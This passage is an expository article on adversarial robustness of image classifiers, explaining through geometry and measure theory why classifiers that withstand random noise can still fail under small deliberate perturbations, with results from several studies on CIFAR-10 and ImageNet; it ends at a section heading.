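# Misclassified regions of zero measure: why robustness to random noise does not give robustness to deliberate attack

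## Random noise, deliberate attacks and the set of misclassified inputs

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "aeroplane". Robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label when the input changes a little. The change may be random, such as electrical noise from a camera sensor, or an attacker may choose it to cause a mistake. Many image classifiers handle random changes well but deliberate ones very badly, even when the random changes are larger.

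A classifier can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack, largely because of geometry. The smaller the volume of misclassified inputs around a photograph, the less often random noise produces one of them. An attacker needs to find only one, and a single point or a very thin layer of points can lie close to the photograph while occupying almost no volume or none.

### Images as points in space

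A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions, much as latitude and longitude are the coordinates of a place on a map. The classifier is a function f that assigns a label to every point in the space, including the vast majority that don't look like a picture of anything. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

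The error set, E, consists of all the points that f labels wrongly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define robustness to noise and robustness to attack as two properties of this set, which is the clearest way to see how a classifier can have the first without the second.

A disturbance is a list v of n numbers added to the image x to give x + v. Its size is measured by a norm. The Euclidean norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The maximum-change norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, the maximum-change norm is 0.031 and the Euclidean norm is 1.74. If only one coordinate changes, by 0.5, both norms equal 0.5.

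The attacker's size limit, ε, caps the size of the change in whichever norm the analyst has chosen. A claim of robustness has a definite meaning only if it specifies both the norm and ε, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both in its definition. A maximum-change limit models many tiny changes spread over the image, while a Euclidean limit restricts the total change, and neither matches human perception perfectly. Changes within a conventional limit can also be visible. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the maximum-change norm, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which people recognised altered images over 80% of the time at that size, but did poorly on the smallest alterations.

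### What counts as an error

To say that a classifier has misclassified an altered image, one has to know the image's right label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) found three rules in use. Researchers compare the classifier's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original, with the true label of the original, or with the true label of the altered image. Only a mismatch with the last of these guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers can seldom make this comparison, because nobody has labelled the altered images.

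The usual solution is to assume that a small disturbance does not change the true label, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". If this holds and the classifier was right about the original input, all three rules agree. Ford and colleagues adopt the assumption outright, as do many researchers who study random corruption.

The assumption that changes of size up to ε leave the correct label unchanged can fail. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers altered handwritten digits within a norm limit, trying to turn one digit into another, and then asked people what they saw. People still agreed on the original label for 74 of 100 images altered under one norm, but for only 34 of 100 under another. If people now see a different digit, a classifier that keeps the original label is wrong. *Fundamental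 Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that classifiers more resistant to ordinary attacks agreed with people less often on images of this kind. The assumption therefore holds only if ε is small enough, and how small depends on the images and the norm.

### Two definitions of robustness

Take an image x with true label y that the classifier gets right. Noise robustness at x is the probability that x keeps its correct label under a random disturbance:

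noise robustness at x = P(x + v is not in E) = 1 − μ

Here v comes from a noise distribution the analyst chooses, and the noise error rate μ is the share of random disturbances that land in the error set. Some papers call this quantity probabilistic robustness or corruption robustness.

Adversarial robustness at x is a yes-or-no matter. The classifier has it if no disturbance within the size limit leads to an error:

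adversarial robustness at x: x + v is outside E for every v of norm ε or less

Equivalently, the classifier is adversarially robust at x when r is greater than ε, where r is the nearest-error distance, the length of the smallest disturbance that causes an error. Ford and colleagues score a whole classifier's robustness to noise by the share of noisy images it labels correctly, and its robustness to attack by the share of clean images whose nearest error is farther away than ε.

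Noise robustness therefore depends on how large the error set is near x, and adversarial robustness depends on whether it is empty there. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives one definition for uniform random noise and another for the smallest disturbance that changes the classifier's answer. Recent work, such as *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), still pairs the two kinds of robustness. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) treat random and worst-case disturbances as the two ends of a continuous scale.

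Robustness to deliberate attack implies robustness to random noise, but not the reverse. If no input within distance ε of x is misclassified, then noise that never exceeds ε cannot cause an error. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that, for a whole classifier, the adversarial score never exceeds the noise score, provided the noise stays within the attacker's limit. Even when the noise score is high, the adversarial score can be as low as zero.

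Robustness to random noise and robustness to deliberate attack also require different evidence. Random samples can be used to estimate the share of inputs that are misclassified, and the estimate improves with more samples. However many samples are classified correctly, they cannot show that the set of misclassified inputs is empty, and checking every input is infeasible. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) classes the exact calculation of adversarial robustness as intractable, since even a small greyscale image of a digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within the perturbation limit.

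### Measure, and three measures that people confuse

A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. Length is a measure on a line, area is a measure on the plane, and volume extends the idea to three or more dimensions. If a set is split into separate pieces, its size must equal the sum of their sizes. Probability obeys the same rule, so it is also a measure, with a total of 1.

A set of zero measure has size zero but need not be empty. For example, a line segment of length 2 in the plane can be covered by a strip of width 0.01, which has area 0.02, or by a strip of width 0.0001, which has area 0.0002. The strip can be made as narrow as we like, so the segment's area is smaller than every positive number and must be 0. A single point or a curve in the plane also has zero measure, as does a flat sheet of 3,071 dimensions in a space of 3,072. Events of probability zero can therefore happen.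 A dart lands on some exact point of the board, although each exact point had probability zero before the throw.

At least three measures come up in discussions of robustness, and a set can be large under one of them and negligible under another.

Volume is pure geometry. It depends neither on which images exist nor on what kind of noise a camera makes.

μ measures the error set by its probability under the chosen noise. If the noise is uniform over a ball of radius δ around x, μ is the share of the ball's volume that lies in the error set. Other kinds of noise make some disturbances more likely than others, so μ depends on the noise chosen.

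Probability under the data is the chance that the next real image falls in a given set. Test accuracy estimates it, so an accuracy of 95% means that the error set has a probability of about 5% under the data. A set's probability is a poor guide to its volume. Images that look like television static could fill nearly all of the 3,072-dimensional space and still have a probability of essentially zero under the data, because real images almost never look like static.

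Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report large gaps between accuracy under random noise and accuracy under attack in *PRBench*, a benchmark for noise robustness. They trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, and it labelled 94.85% of the test images correctly. For each of those correctly labelled images, they drew 100 noisy copies with uniform changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate, and on average 97.64% of the copies kept the right label. Because this noise is uniform, the remaining 2.4% or so is also an estimate of how much of the surrounding volume the error set fills. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of automated attacks, the network labelled 0.0% of the test images correctly. ViT-Large, a far larger transformer model, scored 98.46% on clean images, 99.3% under the same noise and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

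Robustness to random noise also depends on the noise distribution. At a nominal size of 0.08, the ResNet-18 kept the right label on 76.19% of copies with uniform noise but on only 61.88% with Gaussian noise. A noise robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the noise distribution, just as an attack result is hard to interpret without its ε.

### A disc, a line and a strip

Robustness to random noise and robustness to deliberate attack can differ even in two dimensions. Let x be a correctly classified input at the centre of a disc of radius 1, and suppose that every point in the disc has the same true label. The classifier is right everywhere in the disc except on a horizontal line 0.1 above the centre. The noise moves x to a point chosen uniformly at random from the disc, so δ = 1.

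The part of the line inside the disc is about 1.99 long but has area 0, while the disc has area π. The noise error rate is therefore μ = 0/π = 0, and noise robustness at x is 1. Even if a million points are drawn at random from the disc, the probability that any of them lands on the line is 0. Yet the nearest-error distance is r = 0.1, so any attacker with a limit ε of 0.1 or more can cause an error by moving the input 0.1 to the north. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call such a classifier probabilistically stable and deterministically unstable.

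The distinction corresponds to the one between a function's maximum and its essential supremum, which is the largest value once sets of zero measure are ignored. If each point of the disc scores 1 when the classifier gets it wrong and 0 when it gets it right, the maximum is 1, because of the misclassified line, and the essential supremum is 0. For this reason, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) describe the essential supremum as a weaker adversary in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*.

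The undisturbed input is a single point, so it also has zero measure. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this matters. A classifier has to separate two data points, but a thin spike of the misclassified region covers one of them, so the classifier gets that point wrong. A criterion that measures only the share of misclassified disturbances does not register this error, because nearly all disturbances of the point land outside the spike. The paper fixes this by counting a misclassified input as an error regardless of how the points around it are classified.

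All of this depends on the noise being spread over the disc. Suppose instead that the noise always moves the input by exactly 0.1, in one of the four compass directions at random. The line still has zero area, but a quarter of the disturbances now land on it. If the noise always moves the input 0.1 to the north, every disturbance lands on the line, and the noise acts as an attack. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if any noise distribution within the limit is allowed, including one that puts all its probability on a single disturbance, the lowest possible noise score equals the adversarial score.

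If the line in the darts example is thickened into a strip of width 0.001, with its near edge still 0.1 from the centre, the strip's area is about 1.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199. Dividing by π gives μ ≈ 0.00063, or one hit in about 1,600 throws. Random sampling can now find the errors in principle, but if a tester throws 100 darts, the number of noisy copies that Zhang and colleagues draw for each image, there is about a 94% chance that all of them miss the strip. An attacker can still reach it by moving 0.1 from the centre.

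μ and r can also change separately. Making the strip ten times as wide, with its near edge left in place, raises μ about tenfold and leaves r at 0.1. Sliding the original strip inward until it is only 0.01 from the centre cuts r to a tenth of its value but raises μ by only about half a percent. In the plane, the misclassified region has to be this thin for the darts to almost always miss it. In 3,072 dimensions, it can fill everything beyond a nearby flat boundary and random noise will still hardly ever reach it.

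## Why random noise rarely crosses a nearby flat boundary

Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance r from a correctly classified image x with n dimensions, and the classifier gets everything beyond the boundary wrong. The error set is then a half-space, which has infinite volume. An attacker enters it by moving x a distance r straight towards the boundary. Random noise typically has to be about √n times as long to get there, because nearly all of its movement is parallel to the boundary.

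### Most of the movement is sideways

The direction w points straight at the boundary. A disturbance v moves x across the boundary only if its component along w, the part of the movement towards the boundary, is greater than r. The other n − 1 directions are at right angles to w, and movement along them brings x no closer to the boundary.

Let v have length δ and a direction chosen uniformly at random, and turn the coordinate axes so that the first one points along w. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the n components of v add up to δ². The noise favours no direction, so every component has the same average square, δ²/n, and the component towards the boundary has a typical size of δ/√n. It reaches r when

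δ ≈ r√n

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 dimensions, so √n ≈ 55. If the nearest error is 0.5 away, random noise must have a length of about 28 to cross the boundary with any regularity.

In high dimensions the component towards the boundary follows a bell curve almost exactly, with mean 0 and standard deviation δ/√n. The noise error rate is therefore

μ ≈ Φ(−r√n/δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At δ = r√n this gives 16%. However long the noise, μ stays below one half, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. Below r√n it drops steeply. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise 20 times as long as r crosses about once in 360 draws, and noise 10 times as long crosses about 1.5 times in 100 million.

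Gaussian noise adds an independent normal number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Its component in any fixed direction is also normal with standard deviation σ, so μ = Φ(−r/σ) exactly. Noise with σ = r therefore crosses the boundary 16% of the time in any number of dimensions, but its length is about r√n, which is √n times the length of the attack.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* contains an early proof of the √n factor for linear classifiers, which have a single flat boundary. The theorem bounds how long the noise can be before the classifier's failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. For a limit of 1%, that length is between 0.31 and 1.07 times r√n, averaged over the data. The paper also reports a test of a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, on 784-pixel images scaled to length 1. The smallest successful attack had an average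 length of 0.08, and the noise could reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of noisy copies changed label. The ratio is about 12, which matches the bell-curve formula. Two classifiers with curved (polynomial) boundaries had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5.

The √n factor depends on the noise having no special relation to w. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the result to Gaussian noise with correlated coordinates and to noise spread evenly over balls in other norms. With correlated noise, the factor depends on how much of the variance falls along w, so noise concentrated in a few directions that include w crosses the boundary at a much smaller size. The factor can also vanish if the classifier looks at a single pixel and the noise changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Only the noise in that one pixel then counts, and an attacker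 limited to a maximum change per pixel has almost no advantage over random noise. For a boundary facing in a typical direction, though, the factor remains of order √n for all these kinds of noise except the sparsest, where it is slightly larger.

### A bound for noise drawn from a ball

Sutton and colleagues draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ around x. In 3,072 dimensions this is nearly the same as using noise of length exactly δ, because about 95% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost thousandth of its radius. A flat boundary at distance r from x cuts a cap off the ball, and μ is the fraction of the ball's volume in that cap.

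Their proof fits the cap inside a simpler shape. Take the boundary point nearest to x and draw a smaller ball around it with radius √(δ² − r²), just large enough to reach the circle where the boundary cuts the surface of the big ball. The cap fits inside half of this smaller ball. Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, so

μ ≤ ½ × (√(δ² − r²)/δ)ⁿ = ½(1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2)

With n = 3,072 and δ = 5r, the bracket is 0.96 and the exponent is 1,536, which gives an error probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per draw. A tester who had drawn a billion noisy copies a second since the Big Bang would probably not have seen one error. In two dimensions, with the same ratio of δ to r, the cap takes up 37% of the disc.

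The bound concerns a single image near a boundary and does not show how common such images are. Sutton and colleagues describe a model in which they are typical. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centres lie a short distance 2a apart, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily, but a high-dimensional ball has almost all its volume close to any flat slice through its centre, so nearly every input lies about a from the boundary, on the correct side. As the dimension n grows, accuracy approaches 100%, nearly every input becomes vulnerable to an attack slightly longer than a, and the chance that noise of a fixed length causes an error approaches zero. In a simulation with a = 0.05, errors became very rare in high dimensions even when the noise had a radius of 2.5, or 50 times a. Because the boundary is the same for all inputs, a perturbation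 that moves one input well across it also moves most others of its class across.

### An attacker who can search only some directions

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies semi-random noise, which is partly random and partly chosen. The attacker searches the subspace spanned by m random directions for the shortest disturbance that changes the label. The attacker is confined to one random line when m = 1, and can move in any direction when m equals n, the dimension of the input space.

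The best move within the subspace is the one that points as nearly as possible towards the boundary. Each of the m available directions captures on average 1/n of the squared length of w, so together they capture m/n of it. The best available move therefore makes progress towards the boundary at a rate of √(m/n) per unit of length, and the attacker needs a disturbance of length

r_m ≈ r√(n/m)

An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a disturbance only ten times as long as the shortest one that would work. In high-resolution images, the shortest one is often so small that a disturbance ten times as long is still hard to see.

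For a classifier with flat boundaries, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues bounds r_m between √ζ₁ r√(n/m) and √ζ₂ r√(n/m). The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on a failure probability p chosen in advance, but not on n. The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)p for a classifier with L classes. At p = 0.05, √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, so the estimate is tight. For a single random line (m = 1) it is loose, ranging from 0.31 r√n to about 33 r√n. Some of this width is unavoidable because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away. Half of all random lines cross the boundary within about 1.5 r√n.

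Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on LeNet, a small early image network, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They also tested two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 150,528 numbers per image at the usual input size. For each network, they took 1,000 images and searched for the shortest disturbance that changed each image's label, both within a random subspace chosen for that image and without restriction. The subspaces ranged from a quarter to a hundredth of all dimensions. For the smallest subspaces, the formula predicts that the restricted disturbance will be 10 times as long as the unrestricted one. The measured ratios averaged 10.4 for both VGG networks, 10.5 for LeNet on digits and 11.0 for LeNet on CIFAR-10.

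This is close agreement, given that nobody designed these networks to have flat boundaries. But both lengths come from an approximate search, and if it overshoots both by the same proportion, the error cancels out of the ratio. The measurements also stop at 1% of the dimensions, far from the single random line that corresponds to pure noise. At 1%, the standard deviation across images was about 6% of the predicted length for VGG-F but 34% for LeNet on digits, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight.

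Two demonstrations illustrate the formula with pictures. In the first, VGG-F correctly labelled a photograph of a cauliflower, and Fawzi and colleagues changed the label to "artichoke" in three ways. Random noise had to be plainly visible to do this, since √n is about 400 here. A search over ten random directions needed much fainter noise, and the full attack needed the least. In the second, the attacker could only add copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions, sizes and strengths. These copies made up about 1/228 of the dimensions. A mixture of them still changed a network's label to "pineapple" without visibly changing the picture. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because words are not random directions.

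### How flat the boundary has to be

Neural networks do not have perfectly flat boundaries, and the curvature matters because noise travels a long way sideways before it has moved a distance r towards the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). Noise of length r√(n/m) moves almost entirely sideways, so the departure is about r²n/(2mR). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rn/(2m).

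Fawzi and colleagues make this precise. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying entirely on one side, and they take the smaller of the results for the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. Their theorem for curved boundaries requires

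κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/n)

Under this condition, the estimate for flat boundaries still holds with slightly wider limits, 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times r√(n/m). The condition applies separately to each pair of classes and excludes classes whose boundaries are far away, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

The condition is hard to meet for pure noise. With m = 1 and n = 3,072, the boundary's bending radius must be more than 15,000 times r, even if we set ζ₂ to 1, its most favourable value. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They plotted slices of the boundary through an image, its nearest error and a random direction, and found very little bending except at the corners. Using the curvature seen in one set of slices, they found that the condition was satisfied for m as small as a thousandth of n. A few flat-looking slices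 are only indirect evidence, because κ is defined by the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

Franceschi and colleagues replace the condition with one that concerns only the neighbourhood of x. Within a ball around x large enough to hold the relevant noise, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from x. The limits for flat boundaries then change only by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, plus a small adjustment to the failure rate for Gaussian noise. The boundary may have any number of kinks between the planes, so the condition better suits modern networks, many of which are built from piecewise linear functions and have kinked boundaries.

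### Noise and attacks on the same images

Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with deliberate attack on each image. They trained a separate small convolutional network to distinguish each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and with a few sign types from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs. For ImageNet they used two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images, and counted any change of label as a success.

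For each correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the network's training loss rises fastest, then tried 256 evenly spaced step lengths from 0 to 5 in that direction. The attack size for an image was the shortest step that changed its label. The average attack size on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.35 for cats and dogs to 1.47 for automobiles and horses. They then drew 2,000 random disturbances from a ball and scaled them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the attack size. An image counted as failing if even one of the 2,000 noisy copies changed label, so the shares of failing images below are much higher than the noise error rate μ.

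| Test images | Numbers per image | Attack succeeded | Noise at 2× attack size | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | near 0 | near 0 | 1.4% |

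The shares in the noise columns are out of the images on which the attack had succeeded. For the first three collections, the figures are medians over problems that pair each class with the next one in the list.

At twice the attack size, 2,000 random attempts almost never caused the misclassification that one calculated step had caused. Even at ten times the attack size, the noise was less than a fifth of the r√n that a flat boundary would require for a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet images were misclassified least often, and Sutton and colleagues suggest that the images' much higher dimension may be the reason. The networks and the task also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. On CIFAR-10, results varied widely between pairs of classes. At five times the attack size, noise caused misclassification in 0.1% of attackable test images for the frog and horse pair, and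 in 16.6% for the aeroplane and truck pair.

The network classified one photograph of a cat as an aeroplane after an attack of length 1.94, which changed no colour value by more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise ten times as long, at 19.4, changed some values by more than 1.6, yet only 83 of the 2,000 noisy copies changed label.

### Why real networks fail more often than the flat formula predicts

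Those 83 failures are far more than a flat boundary would produce. At five times the attack size, the bound of 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per draw gives an image at most about a 6 × 10⁻²⁵ chance of failing at least once in 2,000 draws, but 2.6% of attackable CIFAR-10 images failed in the experiment. At ten times the attack size, at most 0.02% of images should fail under the bound, but about 41% did. For ImageNet, the bound at ten times the attack size is around 10⁻³²⁹ per draw, but between 1% and 3% of images failed.

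One reason is that the attack did not always find the nearest error. It searched along a single line, so its size can exceed r by any amount. Noise shorter than r cannot cause an error, yet a few images failed when the noise was no longer than the attack, so an error must have lain closer than the one the attack found. This happened for 0.26% of attackable test images of birds and cats and 1.84% for one pair of traffic signs. That pair had by far the shortest attacks in the GTSRB tests, averaging 0.24. The step lengths were also about 0.02 apart, which would overstate r many times over for an image almost on the boundary.

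Even modest overshooting greatly changes the prediction, because r appears in an exponent. If the attack size were 3.4 times the true r, noise at five times the attack size would be about 17 times r, and a flat boundary would produce about one error in 2,000 draws. The cat's 83 failures fit a flat boundary at a distance of about 0.6, less than a third of the attack size. On ImageNet, the attack would have to overshoot by a factor of about twelve to explain a single failure in 2,000 draws of noise at ten times the attack size, so overshooting is less likely to be the whole explanation there.

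Curved boundaries are the other likely reason. Sutton and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for uneven boundaries, where the surface may rise and fall around a flat plane with a slope of at most L. Noise of length δ moves the input sideways by almost δ, and over that distance the surface can come closer by as much as Lδ. The exponential guarantee therefore applies only to inputs farther than about Lδ from the boundary. With noise of length 5r, a slope of one fifth is enough to remove the guarantee. Such a boundary doesn't necessarily produce many errors, because the surface would have to slope towards the input in most of the directions the noise takes.

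These results are compatible with the close agreement that Fawzi and colleagues found. They measured an average length, which changes by only a few per cent if the boundary bends slightly or the search overshoots slightly. Sutton and colleagues measured how often a very rare event happens, and the same imperfections can raise that frequency by twenty orders of magnitude or more. The flat model predicts the scale on which noise becomes dangerous, r√n, much better than it predicts the exact number of failures well below that scale. Anyone who uses it to infer a distance from an error rate has to allow for this inaccuracy.

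### Inputs that lie almost on the boundary

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random noise of moderate length easily causes errors, however high the dimension. A flat boundary through the centre of a ball of radius 1 divides it into two classes, and the classifier labels every input correctly. Most of the ball's volume lies very close to the boundary, so in n dimensions a typical input is only about 1/√n from it. In 3,072 dimensions, half of all inputs lie within about 0.012 of the boundary.

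If the noise is also drawn from a ball of radius 1, its component across the cut has the same distribution as the input's position relative to the cut. Its size therefore exceeds the input's distance from the boundary half the time, and it points towards the boundary half the time, so a quarter of all noisy copies end up on the wrong side for every n. Sutton and colleagues prove that for noise of any fixed radius the error rate stays above some positive level as the dimension grows, and in their simulations it stays roughly constant.

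If the two halves move apart so that each ends 0.1 from the boundary, r is at least 0.1 for every input. In 3,072 dimensions, the share of noisy copies that cross then falls from 25% to less than one in ten million. A gap between the classes is usually good because it protects every input against attacks shorter than 0.1. But it also keeps random testing from revealing that slightly longer attacks succeed on most inputs.

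The √n ratio holds in both versions. When the halves touch, a typical input is at a distance r of about 1/√n from the boundary, so noise of length 1 is √n times as long as the attack. The noise causes errors because r shrinks as the dimension grows, and an attacker can cause the same error with a disturbance of only about 0.01.

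## What an error rate under noise implies about the nearest error

Ford and colleagues use the flat-boundary model to infer the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. In this model, even a nearby boundary causes few errors under noise, so a network that makes a few such errors probably has a boundary nearby. In their view, noise errors and attack errors are one phenomenon, and small attacks need no explanation beyond the error rates that networks already show on noisy images. This view is compatible with the claim that random noise misses what an attacker finds, because errors under noise suggest that an error is nearby, but the absence of errors under noise does not rule one out.

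### From an error rate to a distance

Under Gaussian noise, a flat boundary produces a noise error rate of μ = Φ(−r/σ), so

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, takes a probability and returns the point on the bell curve with that much probability below it. For μ = 0.01 that point is −2.33, so if noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The dimension n affects only how the distance to the error compares with the length of the noise, which is about σ√n. In three dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 is about 0.17 long, which is less than the distance to the error. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with the same σ is 5.54 long, about 24 times that distance.

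| Noise error rate μ at σ = 0.1 | Distance r to a flat boundary | Noise length divided by r, for n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.23 | 24 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 15 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 | 10 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.93 | 6 |

The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors become rarer. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in 10²⁰ moves the boundary only four times as far away. Ford and colleagues note that even at σ = 0.6, which makes a photograph look very grainy, a network with flat boundaries would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ for its nearest error to be more than 5 away.

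The slow growth also makes the formula much less sensitive to mistakes in its input than the reverse prediction, from distance to error rate, which failed badly in the experiments of Sutton and colleagues. If someone mistakes a true error rate of 0.1% for 1%, the inferred distance falls only from 0.31 to 0.23.

### An inequality for error sets of any shape

Real boundaries need not be flat, so Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s that makes no assumption about the network. It is related to the older result that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with a given area. A disc therefore gains the least area when it grows outwards by a thin margin. Among sets with a given probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space gains the least probability when it grows outwards.

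Take any error set E with noise error rate μ. The inequality is

P(x + v lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

and a half-space gives equality. The right-hand side reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so when μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the half-space formula again, now as an upper limit. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 84% lie within 0.33.

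The limit applies to a typical noisy copy, x + v, and not to the clean image x. For CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x. Suppose a classifier labels everything within 5.7 of x correctly and everything farther away wrongly. The length of the noise hardly varies in high dimensions, so only about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.7. A typical copy is about 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.7 from one, about 25 times the distance that the half-space formula gives. Nobody expects a trained network to behave like this, but the inequality permits it. Inferring how far the clean image is from an error therefore requires a roughly flat boundary; otherwise, that distance has to be measured.

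The inequality also sets no minimum distance to the nearest error. A measurable error rate means that errors lie close to most noisy copies, but errors can also be close when the rate is tiny. A misclassified speck 0.01 from x would produce an error rate under noise far too small to detect. As μ falls to zero, −σΦ⁻¹(μ) grows without limit, so the inequality gives no information when μ = 0, as it is for the disc with a misclassified line near its centre.

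### Distances in trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each dataset, one network was trained in the standard way and one on noisy images. The third CIFAR-10 network was trained on attacked images. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region.

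If the boundary is flat, the nearest error should be 2.33σ away. Ford and colleagues plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most groups lay close to the flat-boundary prediction. The network trained on attacked images deviated most, and its errors were farther away than its error rate under noise predicted. Medians don't show exceptional images, and the attack searched only up to a distance of 1, so the plots are better evidence about typical images than about extreme ones.

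Some individual images match the formula closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. A flat boundary that produced that error rate would be 0.106 away, and the attack found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original, mostly in directions that differed from copy to copy, so averaging cancelled most of that movement. The averaged image was only 0.33 from the original, and the network still got it wrong. The noise errors must have shared a direction, as they would if they all lay behind one flat boundary.

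The prediction fits other images less well. In a second CIFAR-10 example, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, where Ford and colleagues had predicted 0.081. Their prediction matches a noise error rate of 2.1%, but the paper prints 0.21%, which would give 0.115. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies, which predicts a poodle error at 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, 38% of noisy copies would fall on the wrong side of it. The paper gives the noise error rate only for the poodle label, so it is unclear whether noise would also have revealed the closer error.

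Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was already close to the largest that the isoperimetric inequality allows at the network's error rate under noise. Making noisy images much harder to attack would therefore require a lower error rate under noise. Training a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images did lower this rate, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of that network's greater robustness on noisy images to the lower rate.

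The exception was a network for handwritten digits, trained on attacks that could change each pixel by a limited amount. It had learned to round pixel values to black or white, which removes small changes. If the cut-off is at 0.5, a change of 0.3 cannot turn a black pixel white. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no limit on the size of a change, and it pushes about one black pixel in 20 past the cut-off. The network labelled 78.2% of images correctly under this noise, compared with 96.9% for a network trained in the standard way. The training had made the network more robust to small attacks but less robust to noise, so the two kinds of robustness are not always the same phenomenon, at least when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately.

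### Two concentric spheres

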